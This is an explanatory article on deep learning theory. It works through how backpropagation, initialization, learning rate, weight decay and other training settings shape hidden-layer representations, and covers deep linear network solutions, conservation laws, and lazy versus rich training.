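# How Backpropagation and Training Settings Shape Intermediate Representations in Deep Networks

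## What is an intermediate representation, and how does backpropagation change it?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. An intermediate representation is the list of activations that a hidden layer produces for an input. The term also covers the geometry of those lists over many inputs, meaning which inputs are close together in a layer and which are far apart.

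Hidden layers are learned rather than written by hand. The mixing coefficients, or weights, start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the right answers. The training data include a right answer for every input but don't specify what the hidden layers should hold. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made the standard training method famous, described hidden units as units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task."

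In one of their experiments, a small network learned this kind of structure anyway. They trained it to complete facts such as "Colin has aunt ..." about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English or as a grandparent. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six hidden units that received the person's identity mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also completed the four held-out facts correctly.

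We need the equations to start working out why those features appeared and whether a different random start or learning rate would have produced others.

### From input to output

Write $x$ for the input and $h_\ell$ for the activations of layer $\ell$, with $h_0 = x$. Each hidden layer computes

$$z_\ell = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}, \qquad h_\ell = \phi(z_\ell),$$

and the last layer gives the output $\hat y = W_L h_{L-1}$. Here $W_\ell$ is a matrix of weights. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly unit $j$ in the layer below feeds unit $i$. The function $\phi$ acts on each number separately and is usually nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. (Real networks also add a constant to each unit, but this works like one more weight on an input that always equals 1.)

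If $\phi$ is the identity function, the network is a deep linear network. Its matrices multiply to a single matrix, so it can only compute linear functions of the input, although its training is still complicated.

The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how wrong the output is. For squared loss, it is $\mathcal L = \tfrac12\|\hat y - y\|^2$, where $\hat y$ is the output and $y$ is the correct answer. The gradient of the loss contains one slope per weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope.

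### The backward pass

Backpropagation is an efficient way to get all of those slopes at once. It works with an error signal $\delta_\ell$ for each layer, which is the slope of the loss with respect to $z_\ell$, the summed input to that layer's units. At the output, for squared loss, the error signal is just the error:

$$\delta_L = \hat y - y.$$

For every layer below, it follows from the layer above:

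$$\delta_\ell = \phi'(z_\ell)\odot\big(W_{\ell+1}^\top\,\delta_{\ell+1}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals above it, weighted by the same connections that carried its activity upward, times the slope of its own nonlinearity. For ReLU that slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is off, so a silent unit receives no error signal for that input.

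The gradient for each weight matrix then takes a very simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_\ell} = \delta_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^\top .$$

This is an outer product, so the gradient for the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is the error signal at $i$ times the activity at $j$. The error signal comes from above and the activity from below. The gradient is therefore zero whenever $j$ has zero activity or $i$ has no error signal.

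The update from a single example also has rank one, meaning that it acts on only one direction of activity. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) point out in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that this direction is the activity the example produced in the layer below, so the update has its full effect on the input that caused it. A step that averages over several examples averages several of these rank-one matrices.

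Hidden layers are hard to predict because no layer's update can be worked out from that layer alone. The error signal $\delta_\ell$ depends on all the weights above layer $\ell$, and the activity $h_{\ell-1}$ depends on all the weights below it.

### Two ways for a layer to move

Suppose one step has changed every weight matrix a little. The same input now produces a different $z_\ell$, and the change splits into parts, as Yang and colleagues show for the linear case:

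$$\Delta z_\ell = \Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} \;+\; W_\ell\,\Delta h_{\ell-1} \;+\; \Delta W_\ell\,\Delta h_{\ell-1}.$$

The first term is the change in the layer's own weights applied to the old incoming activity. The second is the old weights applied to the change in that activity, which comes from changes in the layers beneath. The last term is the product of the two changes, and it usually matters little when the step is small. The first hidden layer has only the first term because the network's input never changes, but the activity of every later layer can change even if its own weights don't.

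The inherited part can be large. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out what a single gradient step does to every layer of a very wide deep linear network. They tracked each layer's feature kernel, a table of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. One step adds a single new pattern to this table, a pattern that depends on the training targets, and its strength is proportional to

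$$\eta^2\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fraction equals 1 for the first layer, 5 for the second, 14 for the third and 385 for the tenth. If each layer had changed only through its own weights, it would have been 1 everywhere. All of the excess comes from movement in the layers beneath. Their simulations of a ten-layer network approach these values as the width grows. Of course, this is one step from a random start in a network with no nonlinearity, so the exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to a real network in the middle of training.

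### Two networks with the same output

The smallest example is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden activity is $h = w_1 x$ and the output is $\hat y = w_2 h$. The input and target are both 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose one network starts with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (0.5, 0.5)$ and another with $(0.1, 2.5)$. The product of the weights is 0.25 in both cases, so the two networks have the same output and loss.

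The error $\hat y - y$ is −0.75 in both networks, so by the equations above, the first weight changes by $0.1 \times 0.75 \times w_2$ and the second by $0.1 \times 0.75 \times h$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 2.5 |
| Starting output | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Starting hidden activity | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in hidden activity after one step | 0.0375 | 0.1875 |
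| Change in $w_2$ after one step | 0.0375 | 0.0075 |
| Output after one step | 0.289 | 0.721 |
| Hidden activity once the output reaches 1 (very small steps) | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The hidden activity moves five times as far in network B because the error signal reaches the hidden unit through a weight five times as large. The last row shows that if training continues in very small steps until both networks produce exactly the right output, their hidden activities still differ.

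The loss depends only on the product $w_1 w_2$, while the hidden activity depends on $w_1$ alone. The loss therefore constrains the output but not how the product is split between the two weights. The initial weights and the path training takes from them determine that split.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. In a linear network with one hidden layer, multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and $W_2$ by its inverse can stretch, shear or rotate the hidden representation without changing the output for any input (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*). *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows a perfect solution to a small classification task whose hidden activations, when plotted, draw an elephant. Nonlinearities remove much of this freedom, but in a ReLU network one can still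 reorder the units of a layer, or double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the output. Which of these solutions gradient descent reaches is not random.

The example also carries a warning about the word "move". Network B takes the bigger first step, but over the whole of training its hidden activity travels only about 0.30, against 0.50 for network A. Relative to where it started, though, B's activity nearly quadruples while A's only doubles. Chizat and Netrapalli (2023), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, give an identity that makes sense of the first comparison. It holds for practically any architecture at any moment in training, provided the step is very small:

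$$\text{speed of layer } v = \frac{\sum_{\ell\le v}\eta_\ell\,\|\nabla_\ell \mathcal L\|^2}{\cos\theta_v\;\|b_v\|}.$$

The sum in the numerator covers all the weights up to and including layer $v$, and measures how fast their changes are reducing the loss. In the denominator, $b_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations, and $\theta_v$ is the angle between the direction the activations move and the direction that would reduce the loss fastest. For a given reduction in loss, a layer moves less when the backward signal $b_v$ is strong. Network B has the strong backward signal, so a small change in its hidden activity reduces the loss a lot.

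### The training settings and where they enter

A fuller version of the update, for one layer and one step, is

$$W_\ell \;\leftarrow\; W_\ell - \eta\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\delta_\ell^{(i)}\,h_{\ell-1}^{(i)\top} + \lambda W_\ell\right).$$

Training settings are the choices that people make before training starts, and most of them are visible in this line.

The initialization scale is the typical size of the random starting weights. It affects the updates only through the initial $W_\ell$, which shape the first activities and error signals. The weights have to be random because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical updates and stay identical. In another experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect mirror symmetry, starting from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3.

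The learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the whole step. Theorists often let it shrink toward zero, so that training becomes a smooth path. This idealization is called gradient flow, and "very small steps" in the table refers to it. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples in each average. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch at every step, which adds noise to the step's direction, while full-batch training uses all the examples every time.

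Weight decay is the term $\lambda W_\ell$, which pulls every weight toward zero at each step. It has been used with backpropagation from the start. In the family-tree experiment, the weights shrank by 0.2% after every update, so only those that kept reducing the error stayed large. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step. It affects the weight update through $h_{\ell-1}$ and $\delta_\ell$, since a unit that is off contributes nothing to either.

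Backpropagation uses the loss function directly only to compute the error signal at the output, then derives the error signals for earlier layers from it. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which penalizes assigning a low probability to the correct label.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The update above is plain SGD with weight decay. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Adam, a very common choice, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move more than they would under SGD.

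These settings interact. The survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with SGD often follows nearly the same path if one doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and takes half as many steps. None of the settings specifies what a unit represents, so one cannot, for example, set unit 2 to encode generation. As Chizat and Netrapalli put it, such settings "only give indirect control" over what the hidden layers learn.

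### Measuring a representation

A hidden layer may have thousands of units, so comparing activations one by one is impractical. Researchers instead collect the activations for $n$ inputs in a matrix $H$, with one row per input and one column per unit. They then subtract each column's average to get $\tilde H$, which is the starting point for most measures of the representation.

The covariance matrix, $\tilde H^\top\tilde H/n$, shows how much each unit varies across inputs and which units vary together. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the layer's activations vary most.

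Effective rank puts a number on how many directions the layer really uses. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, take the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the activation matrix, which give the strength of each direction, turn them into shares $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and compute

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of exactly 2, and strengths of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. Formulas vary, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports this effective rank alongside a version that uses squared singular values, which gives about 1.38 for the same strengths of 3 and 1. Stable rank, a related measure that divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, gives 1.11.

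These measures are related to how well a network trains. Gowda and Mittal followed 4,084 small networks through training and found that in 1,106 of them, a layer's representations became confined to essentially one direction and stayed that way. Under 1% of those networks reached a low training loss. This is a correlation across many different configurations, so it doesn't show that the confinement caused the poor training.

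A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to predict some property from a layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. In the family-tree network, for example, the property could be a person's generation. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

To compare two layers or two networks one needs a similarity score. A popular one is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For two activation matrices $H$ and $M$ over the same inputs, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) gives it as

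$$\text{CKA}(H,M) = \frac{\|\tilde H^\top\tilde M\|_F^2}{\|\tilde H^\top\tilde H\|_F\,\|\tilde M^\top\tilde M\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, a property that *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites as a reason to use it for comparing layers of language models. That is often sensible, but it has a price. Over any set of varied inputs, the hidden activities of networks A and B differ only by a constant factor, so CKA gives them a perfect 1. The difference that the two-weight example turned on disappears.

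### What a precise account would have to predict

Simon and colleagues point out that the architecture, data, loss and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and activation during training. Anyone with enough computing power can find out what a hidden layer will represent by training the network. But each run shows the result for only one configuration and doesn't explain why it occurred.

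A precise account would use those same ingredients, including the settings, to predict each hidden layer's representation before training. It can't reasonably be expected to predict every unit's role, because that depends on the random initialization. But it should predict the representation's geometry, including which inputs a layer places close together, how many directions it uses, and how these change over training and from layer to layer. It should also predict the effect of changing a setting. For example, if someone raises the batch size from 32 to 512, it should predict which layers' effective rank will change, and by how much.

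Simon and colleagues set a similar standard for the theory they hope for. Among other things, it should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that simple measurements can check, and explain the training process, hidden representations and final weights together. Its limits should also be explicit. All of this is easy for the two-weight network and takes only a pocket calculator. With larger networks, a problem arises even before the mathematics gets hard, because the field has no agreed formal definition of a learned "feature" and existing similarity scores can give conflicting results. For now, researchers need to specify a measure before making a prediction about a hidden layer.

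## What can be calculated exactly in networks without nonlinearities?

Deep linear networks can compute only linear functions, but theorists study them because their training is nonlinear. The gradient for each weight matrix depends on all the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that this dependence is enough to produce behavior also seen in ordinary networks, such as long plateaus in the loss followed by sudden drops. They also solved the training equations for a special case, deriving a formula for the hidden representation at every moment of training.

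### The equation for one mode

Take a network with one hidden layer, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, and squared loss. Under gradient flow, averaging the backpropagation equations over the training examples gives

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\,(C - W_2W_1S), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (C - W_2W_1S)\,W_1^\top.$$

Here $C$ is the average of $y\,x^\top$, which measures how the targets vary with the inputs, and $S$ is the average of $x\,x^\top$, which measures how the input features vary with one another. One unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps of gradient descent.

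Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable. Then $S$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ holds everything about the data that affects training. A singular value decomposition splits $C$ into modes:

$$C = \sum_k s_k\, r_k\, v_k^\top.$$

Each mode ties an input direction $v_k$ to an output direction $r_k$, and the singular value $s_k$ is the strength of the tie.

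They also assumed that the starting weights are aligned with the modes. The first matrix sends each $v_k$ to its own hidden direction, at right angles to all the others, and the second matrix sends that hidden direction on to $r_k$. Modes that start this way never interfere with one another, so each needs only two numbers: the strength $a$ with which the first matrix transmits it and the strength $b$ with which the second one does. For a mode of strength $s$,

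$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

This is the two-weight network from the previous section with a target of $s$ instead of 1. Write $u = ab$ for the strength the network has learned so far. By the product rule, $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(s-u)$. The last assumption is that the two layers start out small and balanced, with $a=b$. Then $a^2+b^2 = 2u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u).$$

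The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error. The factor $u$ is there because each layer's gradient passes through the other layer, so when both weights are tiny, both gradients are tiny too. A mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as its error runs out. The time it takes to get from $u_0$ to $u$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}.$$

Suppose the data contain one mode of strength 3 and another of strength 1, and the network starts with strength 0.01 in each. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at $t = \tfrac16\ln 299 \approx 0.95$ and the weak one at $t = \tfrac12\ln 99\approx 2.30$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 6% of its final strength.

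In a network with a single weight matrix, the modes instead follow $du/dt = s-u$, and from the same start both reach half their final strength at about $t = 0.69$. The data are identical, so the hidden layer causes the modes to be learned at different times in the deeper network.

The formula also gives the exact effects of two training settings, the starting strength and the learning rate. If the starting strength falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the half-way times become 1.72 and 4.61, so the gap between the modes roughly doubles. The learning rate changes only the number of steps per unit of time, as long as it is much smaller than $1/s$ for the strongest mode. Simon and colleagues list other factors that strengthen the bias toward strong modes, including more layers, noisier minibatches and a penalty on squared weights. A later section explains how the Muon optimizer changes the order in which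 modes are learned.

Randomly initialized networks only roughly satisfy the alignment and balance assumptions. To test how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 target features. Its learning curves stayed close to the formula's predictions, with some delay because unaligned modes compete. A network with tanh units, whose response is S-shaped, followed similar curves on this task, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. Tanh units are nearly linear when their activity is small, so the formula should work best early in training.

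### What the order does to the hidden representation

In the same solution, the position of an input $x$ along hidden direction $k$ is

$$\sqrt{u_k(t)}\;\, v_k^\top x,$$

up to a rotation of the whole hidden layer. Each mode therefore stretches the representation along one direction as the network learns it. The table follows the two modes from the example. Its last column uses the effective rank formula from the previous section, with the square roots of the two strengths as singular values.

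| Time | Learned strength, strong mode | Learned strength, weak mode | Hidden spread, strong relative to weak | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 4.9 | 1.58 |
| 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 1.92 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 1.93 |

The effective rank falls and then recovers, although the task doesn't change. At time 0.95 the network hasn't yet learned the weak mode, so someone who measured the rank only then might wrongly conclude that the network had settled on a nearly one-dimensional representation.

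Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli give a more meaningful example in the *Supplementary Information* to their paper on semantic development, using a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs are all equally dissimilar. The targets are seven properties, with one shared by all four items, one by the animals, one by the plants, and one unique to each item. The modes of this table are what all four have in common, animal versus plant, canary versus salmon, and oak versus rose, with strengths in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. In the hidden layer, the four items first move together, then split into animals and plants, and then separate into individuals. Saxe and colleagues proved that hierarchical data in general produce this pattern, because broader distinctions have larger singular values.

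Learning the modes in this order also produces temporary errors. For example, the network should predict zero for whether the salmon can fly, since only the canary can. In the final prediction, the shared mode and the animal–plant mode each contribute +¼ and the canary–salmon mode contributes −½, so the total is correctly zero. But before the network has learned the canary–salmon mode, the prediction can rise to nearly ½. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The temporary rise never happens in a network with no hidden layer, because its predictions approach their correct values steadily.

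If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network cannot keep every mode. Saxe and colleagues noted in 2013 that the only stable end point of training keeps the strongest ones. Training can also rest at other combinations, but these are saddle points, and even a tiny push in the right direction lets the weights escape.

### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Networks A and B in the previous section computed the same function as each other at the start and end of training, but finished with different hidden activities. A conservation law explains this. It follows in a few lines from the backpropagation equations, and holds even when the inputs aren't whitened and the weights aren't aligned.

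Let $G_\ell = \delta_\ell h_{\ell-1}^\top$ be the gradient for layer $\ell$. Without nonlinearities, $h_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ and $\delta_\ell = W_{\ell+1}^\top\delta_{\ell+1}$, so

$$G_\ell W_\ell^\top \;=\; \delta_\ell h_\ell^\top \;=\; W_{\ell+1}^\top G_{\ell+1}.$$

Gradient flow changes each weight matrix at the rate $-G$. As a result, $W_\ell W_\ell^\top$ and $W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ both change at the rate $-(\delta_\ell h_\ell^\top + h_\ell\delta_\ell^\top)$. Averaging over examples doesn't affect the argument, and the difference stays fixed:

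$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell W_\ell^\top\Big) = 0.$$

For a single hidden unit, this means the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights never changes. In the two-weight networks, $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ is 0 for network A and 6.24 for network B. Any solution also needs $w_1w_2 = 1$. Together, these conditions give final hidden activities of 1.00 and 0.40, the values in the earlier table.

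When the initial weights are small, the conserved difference is close to zero and stays there even as the weights grow. Neighboring matrices then end up with matching strengths along matching directions, so the hidden layer can't be arbitrarily stretched or sheared. Only its rotation remains undetermined, and rotation doesn't affect CKA and similar scores. For a linear network with whitened inputs and small initial weights, one can therefore predict the geometry of the hidden layer before training.

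Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. The single step of size 0.1 in the earlier table moves network B's difference from 6.24 to 6.20. Weight decay breaks the law systematically. Adding the term $-\lambda W$ to the same derivation makes the difference shrink in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so long training with weight decay gradually removes an initial imbalance.

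### How balanced layers separate classes

In a balanced network with $L$ weight matrices, a mode with final strength $u$ has strength $u^{k/L}$ after the first $k$ matrices. With four matrices and final strengths of 3 and 1, the ratio of the strong mode's spread to the weak mode's grows by the same factor at each layer, from 1.32 in the first hidden layer to 1.73, 2.28, and finally 3 at the output. Every layer represents both distinctions, so the network does not handle fine distinctions in early layers and broad ones in later layers.

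Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, proved a related result for classification. They measured the data separation ratio, which is the variation within classes divided by the variation between classes, so a lower ratio means better separated classes. In a trained deep linear network, each layer multiplies this ratio by roughly

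$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples per class and $\varepsilon$ is the factor by which each layer scales the directions that don't distinguish classes. The reason is fairly simple. The whole network has to amplify the class directions by about $\sqrt n$, and balanced layers share this equally, which gives a factor of $n^{1/L}$ in variance per layer. Variation within classes gets only $\varepsilon^2$. With 10 examples per class, six layers and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, each layer reduces the ratio to about 6% of its previous value.

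The proof assumes equally large classes, at least as many input dimensions as examples, and examples that are nearly orthogonal to one another. It also assumes that the trained weights fit the data with the smallest possible overall matrix, are nearly balanced, and have nearly equal small singular values in the leftover directions. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient flow produces such weights, but only for the case where the data are exactly orthogonal, there are as many dimensions as examples, the weights start as scaled orthogonal matrices, and training reaches a global optimum. In that case $\varepsilon$ equals the initialization scale, so smaller initial weights mean faster compression.

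The other half of the theorem concerns discrimination, which is 1 minus the largest cosine between the averages of any two classes. Wang and colleagues proved that a lower bound on discrimination rises linearly with depth, though they describe discrimination itself as growing linearly. Discrimination also has little room to grow, because the input examples are nearly orthogonal and so the class averages start almost at right angles. The compression result is much stronger because its upper and lower bounds are close together.

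In experiments with three classes of ten examples, six-layer linear networks showed both patterns at initialization scales of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These networks did not meet the theorem's conditions, so the patterns seem to hold more widely than the theorem proves. For this setup, the theorem allows an imbalance of at most about 0.0015 between the last two matrices, but even the smallest scale starts with an imbalance of at least 0.05, which training approximately conserves.

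Wang and colleagues also found approximately the same patterns in ReLU networks of 8, 9 and 16 layers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a seven-layer nonlinear network with one whose last four layers were linear. In both, linear probes could classify the training images almost perfectly after the first few layers, and the later layers then compressed the classes. The linear theory is thus a plausible model for the later layers, once earlier ones have made the classes linearly separable, but it can't explain how the earlier layers do that. (Measurements of class separation across the layers of nonlinear networks come in a later section.)

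The result for discrimination is less robust than the result for compression. With the default random initialization in PyTorch, a common software library, compression in linear networks remained roughly geometric, but the paper contradicts itself about discrimination. The main text reports a roughly linear increase, while the caption to the same plots reports that the increase disappears.

### Is gradient descent necessary for this?

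The results so far all use gradient descent. *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) varied the learning rule while keeping the linear network and the task fixed. The network learned to output the properties of eight animals and plants, again with one input unit per item. The inputs contain no similarities, so any family structure in the hidden layer has to come from the targets.

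Cao and colleagues' main rule, contrastive Hebbian learning, runs the network twice on each input, once freely and once with the output units fixed at the correct values. It then changes each weight by the difference between the two runs in how active the units it connects were together. As the feedback from the output units to the hidden layer approaches zero, the rule becomes gradient descent. Negative feedback gives a rule similar to predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience in which higher layers cancel the activity they predict. Cao and colleagues also added a variable amount of plain Hebbian learning to the first layer. This ignores the targets and strengthens connections between units that are active together, or weakens them if the amount is negative.

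A large range of these rules reached zero training error, but only rules in a region around gradient descent learned broad categories clearly before narrow ones and made the temporary errors described above. Strongly Hebbian mixtures fitted the data especially fast, but their hidden layers didn't reflect the family structure. In those networks, the Hebbian term accounted for most of the change in the first layer, and the targets had little influence on that layer. Every feedback setting tested fitted the data, but strongly negative feedback emphasized the difference between animals and plants, while strongly positive feedback emphasized differences between close relatives like oak and pine.

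These differences affect how a network generalizes new facts. Cao and colleagues taught trained networks that the oak has a new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. A network trained by gradient descent extended the property to other items according to how closely related they were to the oak. A network trained with positive feedback and a very small anti-Hebbian term didn't, because its hidden layer represented close relatives, such as the oak and the pine, as opposites.

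So fitting the data doesn't guarantee a hidden layer shaped by the task, and learning rules other than gradient descent can produce one. The choice of task puts Hebbian learning at a disadvantage, because it can only use structure in the inputs and these inputs had none. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a Hebbian rule could also learn broad categories first if the inputs had family structure.

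### An attempt to include nonlinear networks

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, tried to carry these dynamics over to nonlinear networks by looking at just two inputs at a time. They divide a network at some hidden layer into an encoder, which maps inputs to representations, and a decoder, which maps representations to outputs. If two inputs have nearby representations, one can treat both maps as approximately linear between them. The main assumption is that a large, flexible network changes these two linear maps as if gradient descent acted on them directly. All the details of the architecture then go into two constants, the effective learning rates of the encoder and the decoder.

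With small initial weights, the theory predicts a final hidden distance of

$$\|\Delta h\|^2 = \kappa\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta y\|,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences between the two inputs and between their targets, and $\kappa$ depends on the ratio of the two learning rates. This is what a balanced linear network would do. It has to scale the input difference by $\|\Delta y\|/\|\Delta x\|$ overall, and each half contributes the square root of that. Two inputs with the same target should therefore end up with the same representation.

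Van Rossem and Saxe tested the theory on networks trained on only two examples. After they fitted the two constants, the theory matched the distance between representations, the difference between outputs and a measure of output alignment throughout training. This held for several architectures and nonlinearities.

The theory fails in several cases. One test used XOR, a task with four inputs where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. The theory predicts that the representations of inputs with the same answer will merge. Both pairs merged in a 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network, presumably because the smaller network was too constrained for the main assumption to hold. In the 20-layer network trained on two examples, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers. In earlier layers, the two representations start too far apart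 for the linear approximation to hold. Very large initial weights cause the same problem.

Larger datasets are harder still, because predictions for separate pairs can contradict each other. If the representations of two images of a 3 merge, the representation of a 7 must be equally far from both, but the formula gives two different distances whenever one of the 3s looks more like the 7. On MNIST's handwritten digits, van Rossem and Saxe adjusted the predictions to reduce such conflicts. The predicted distances among 100 images then had a correlation of 0.703 with the distances in a four-layer network, averaged over 50 training runs, so they accounted for about half of the variation. The two constants also have to be fitted to training runs, so the theory can't yet make predictions from the training settings alone. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets.

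## When do hidden layers change during training, and when do they barely move?

The exact results for linear networks mostly assumed small initial weights. A network with two weights is enough to show why this assumption matters. Let its output be $ab - a_0b_0$ and its target be 1, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights and $a_0$ and $b_0$ are their starting values. The output then starts at zero whatever the starting values are.

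If both weights start at 10, their product must rise from 100 to 101, so each weight ends at about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, the product must rise from 0.01 to 1.01, so each weight ends at about 1.005, roughly ten times its starting value. With an input of 1, the hidden activity equals $a$, so the hidden representation barely changes in the first network and grows about tenfold in the second, although both outputs rise by 1.

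The network that starts at 10 is in the lazy regime, where the output changes substantially while the hidden representations hardly move. The other is in the rich regime, where they change substantially and adapt to the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave a test for laziness under squared loss. It uses the quantity

$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2},$$

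where $f_0$ is the initial output, $y$ is the target, $Df$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, and $D^2f$ measures how quickly those slopes change as the weights change. If $\kappa$ is much less than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the slopes change noticeably. In the example, $\kappa = 1/(a_0^2+b_0^2)$, which is 0.005 for the network that starts at 10 and 50 for the one that starts at 0.1. A small value guarantees lazy training, but a large value doesn't rule it out.

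### The neural tangent kernel

If the slopes barely change, a straight-line approximation around the initial weights $w_0$ describes the network throughout training:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This model is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. (Deep linear networks are the other way around.)

To see what this does to training, take a network with one output. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the weights change at the rate $-\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)$, where the sum covers the training examples. By the chain rule, the output for any input $x$ then changes at the rate

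$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. The equation is exact, but $K$ usually changes as the weights do. When the straight-line approximation holds, $K$ keeps its initial value, and training reduces to kernel regression, a method that predicts from fixed similarities between inputs. Those similarities come from the random initial network, so training can't adapt them to the task.

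In the two-weight example, the kernel is $K = a^2+b^2$. During training, it rises from 200 to 202 when the weights start at 10, and from 0.02 to 2.02 when they start at 0.1. This hundredfold growth causes the slow start and sudden rise described in the previous section. With a constant kernel, the error decays exponentially.

Jacot and colleagues proved that very wide fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities can be lazy too. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the initial NTK approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the NTK also stays constant for any fixed length of training.

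A rough count explains why the hidden representations freeze. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and computes $\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$. The usual initialization gives each output weight $a_i$ a size of about $1/\sqrt m$, so that the randomly signed contributions add up to roughly 1. The error signal reaches unit $i$ through $a_i$, so one step changes that unit's activity by about $1/\sqrt m$. However, all $m$ changes push the output in the same direction. Together they change it by about

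$$m\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1.$$

At a width of 10,000, each unit's activity has to move by only about 1%. Jacot and colleagues point out that these tiny changes have a substantial effect collectively, so the lower layers of a lazy network contribute to learning along with the last layer.

### A student and a teacher

Chizat and colleagues showed that a network doesn't have to be very wide to be lazy. Multiplying the output by a large number $\alpha$ makes almost any model lazy, provided its initial output is zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by at most an amount proportional to $1/\alpha$.

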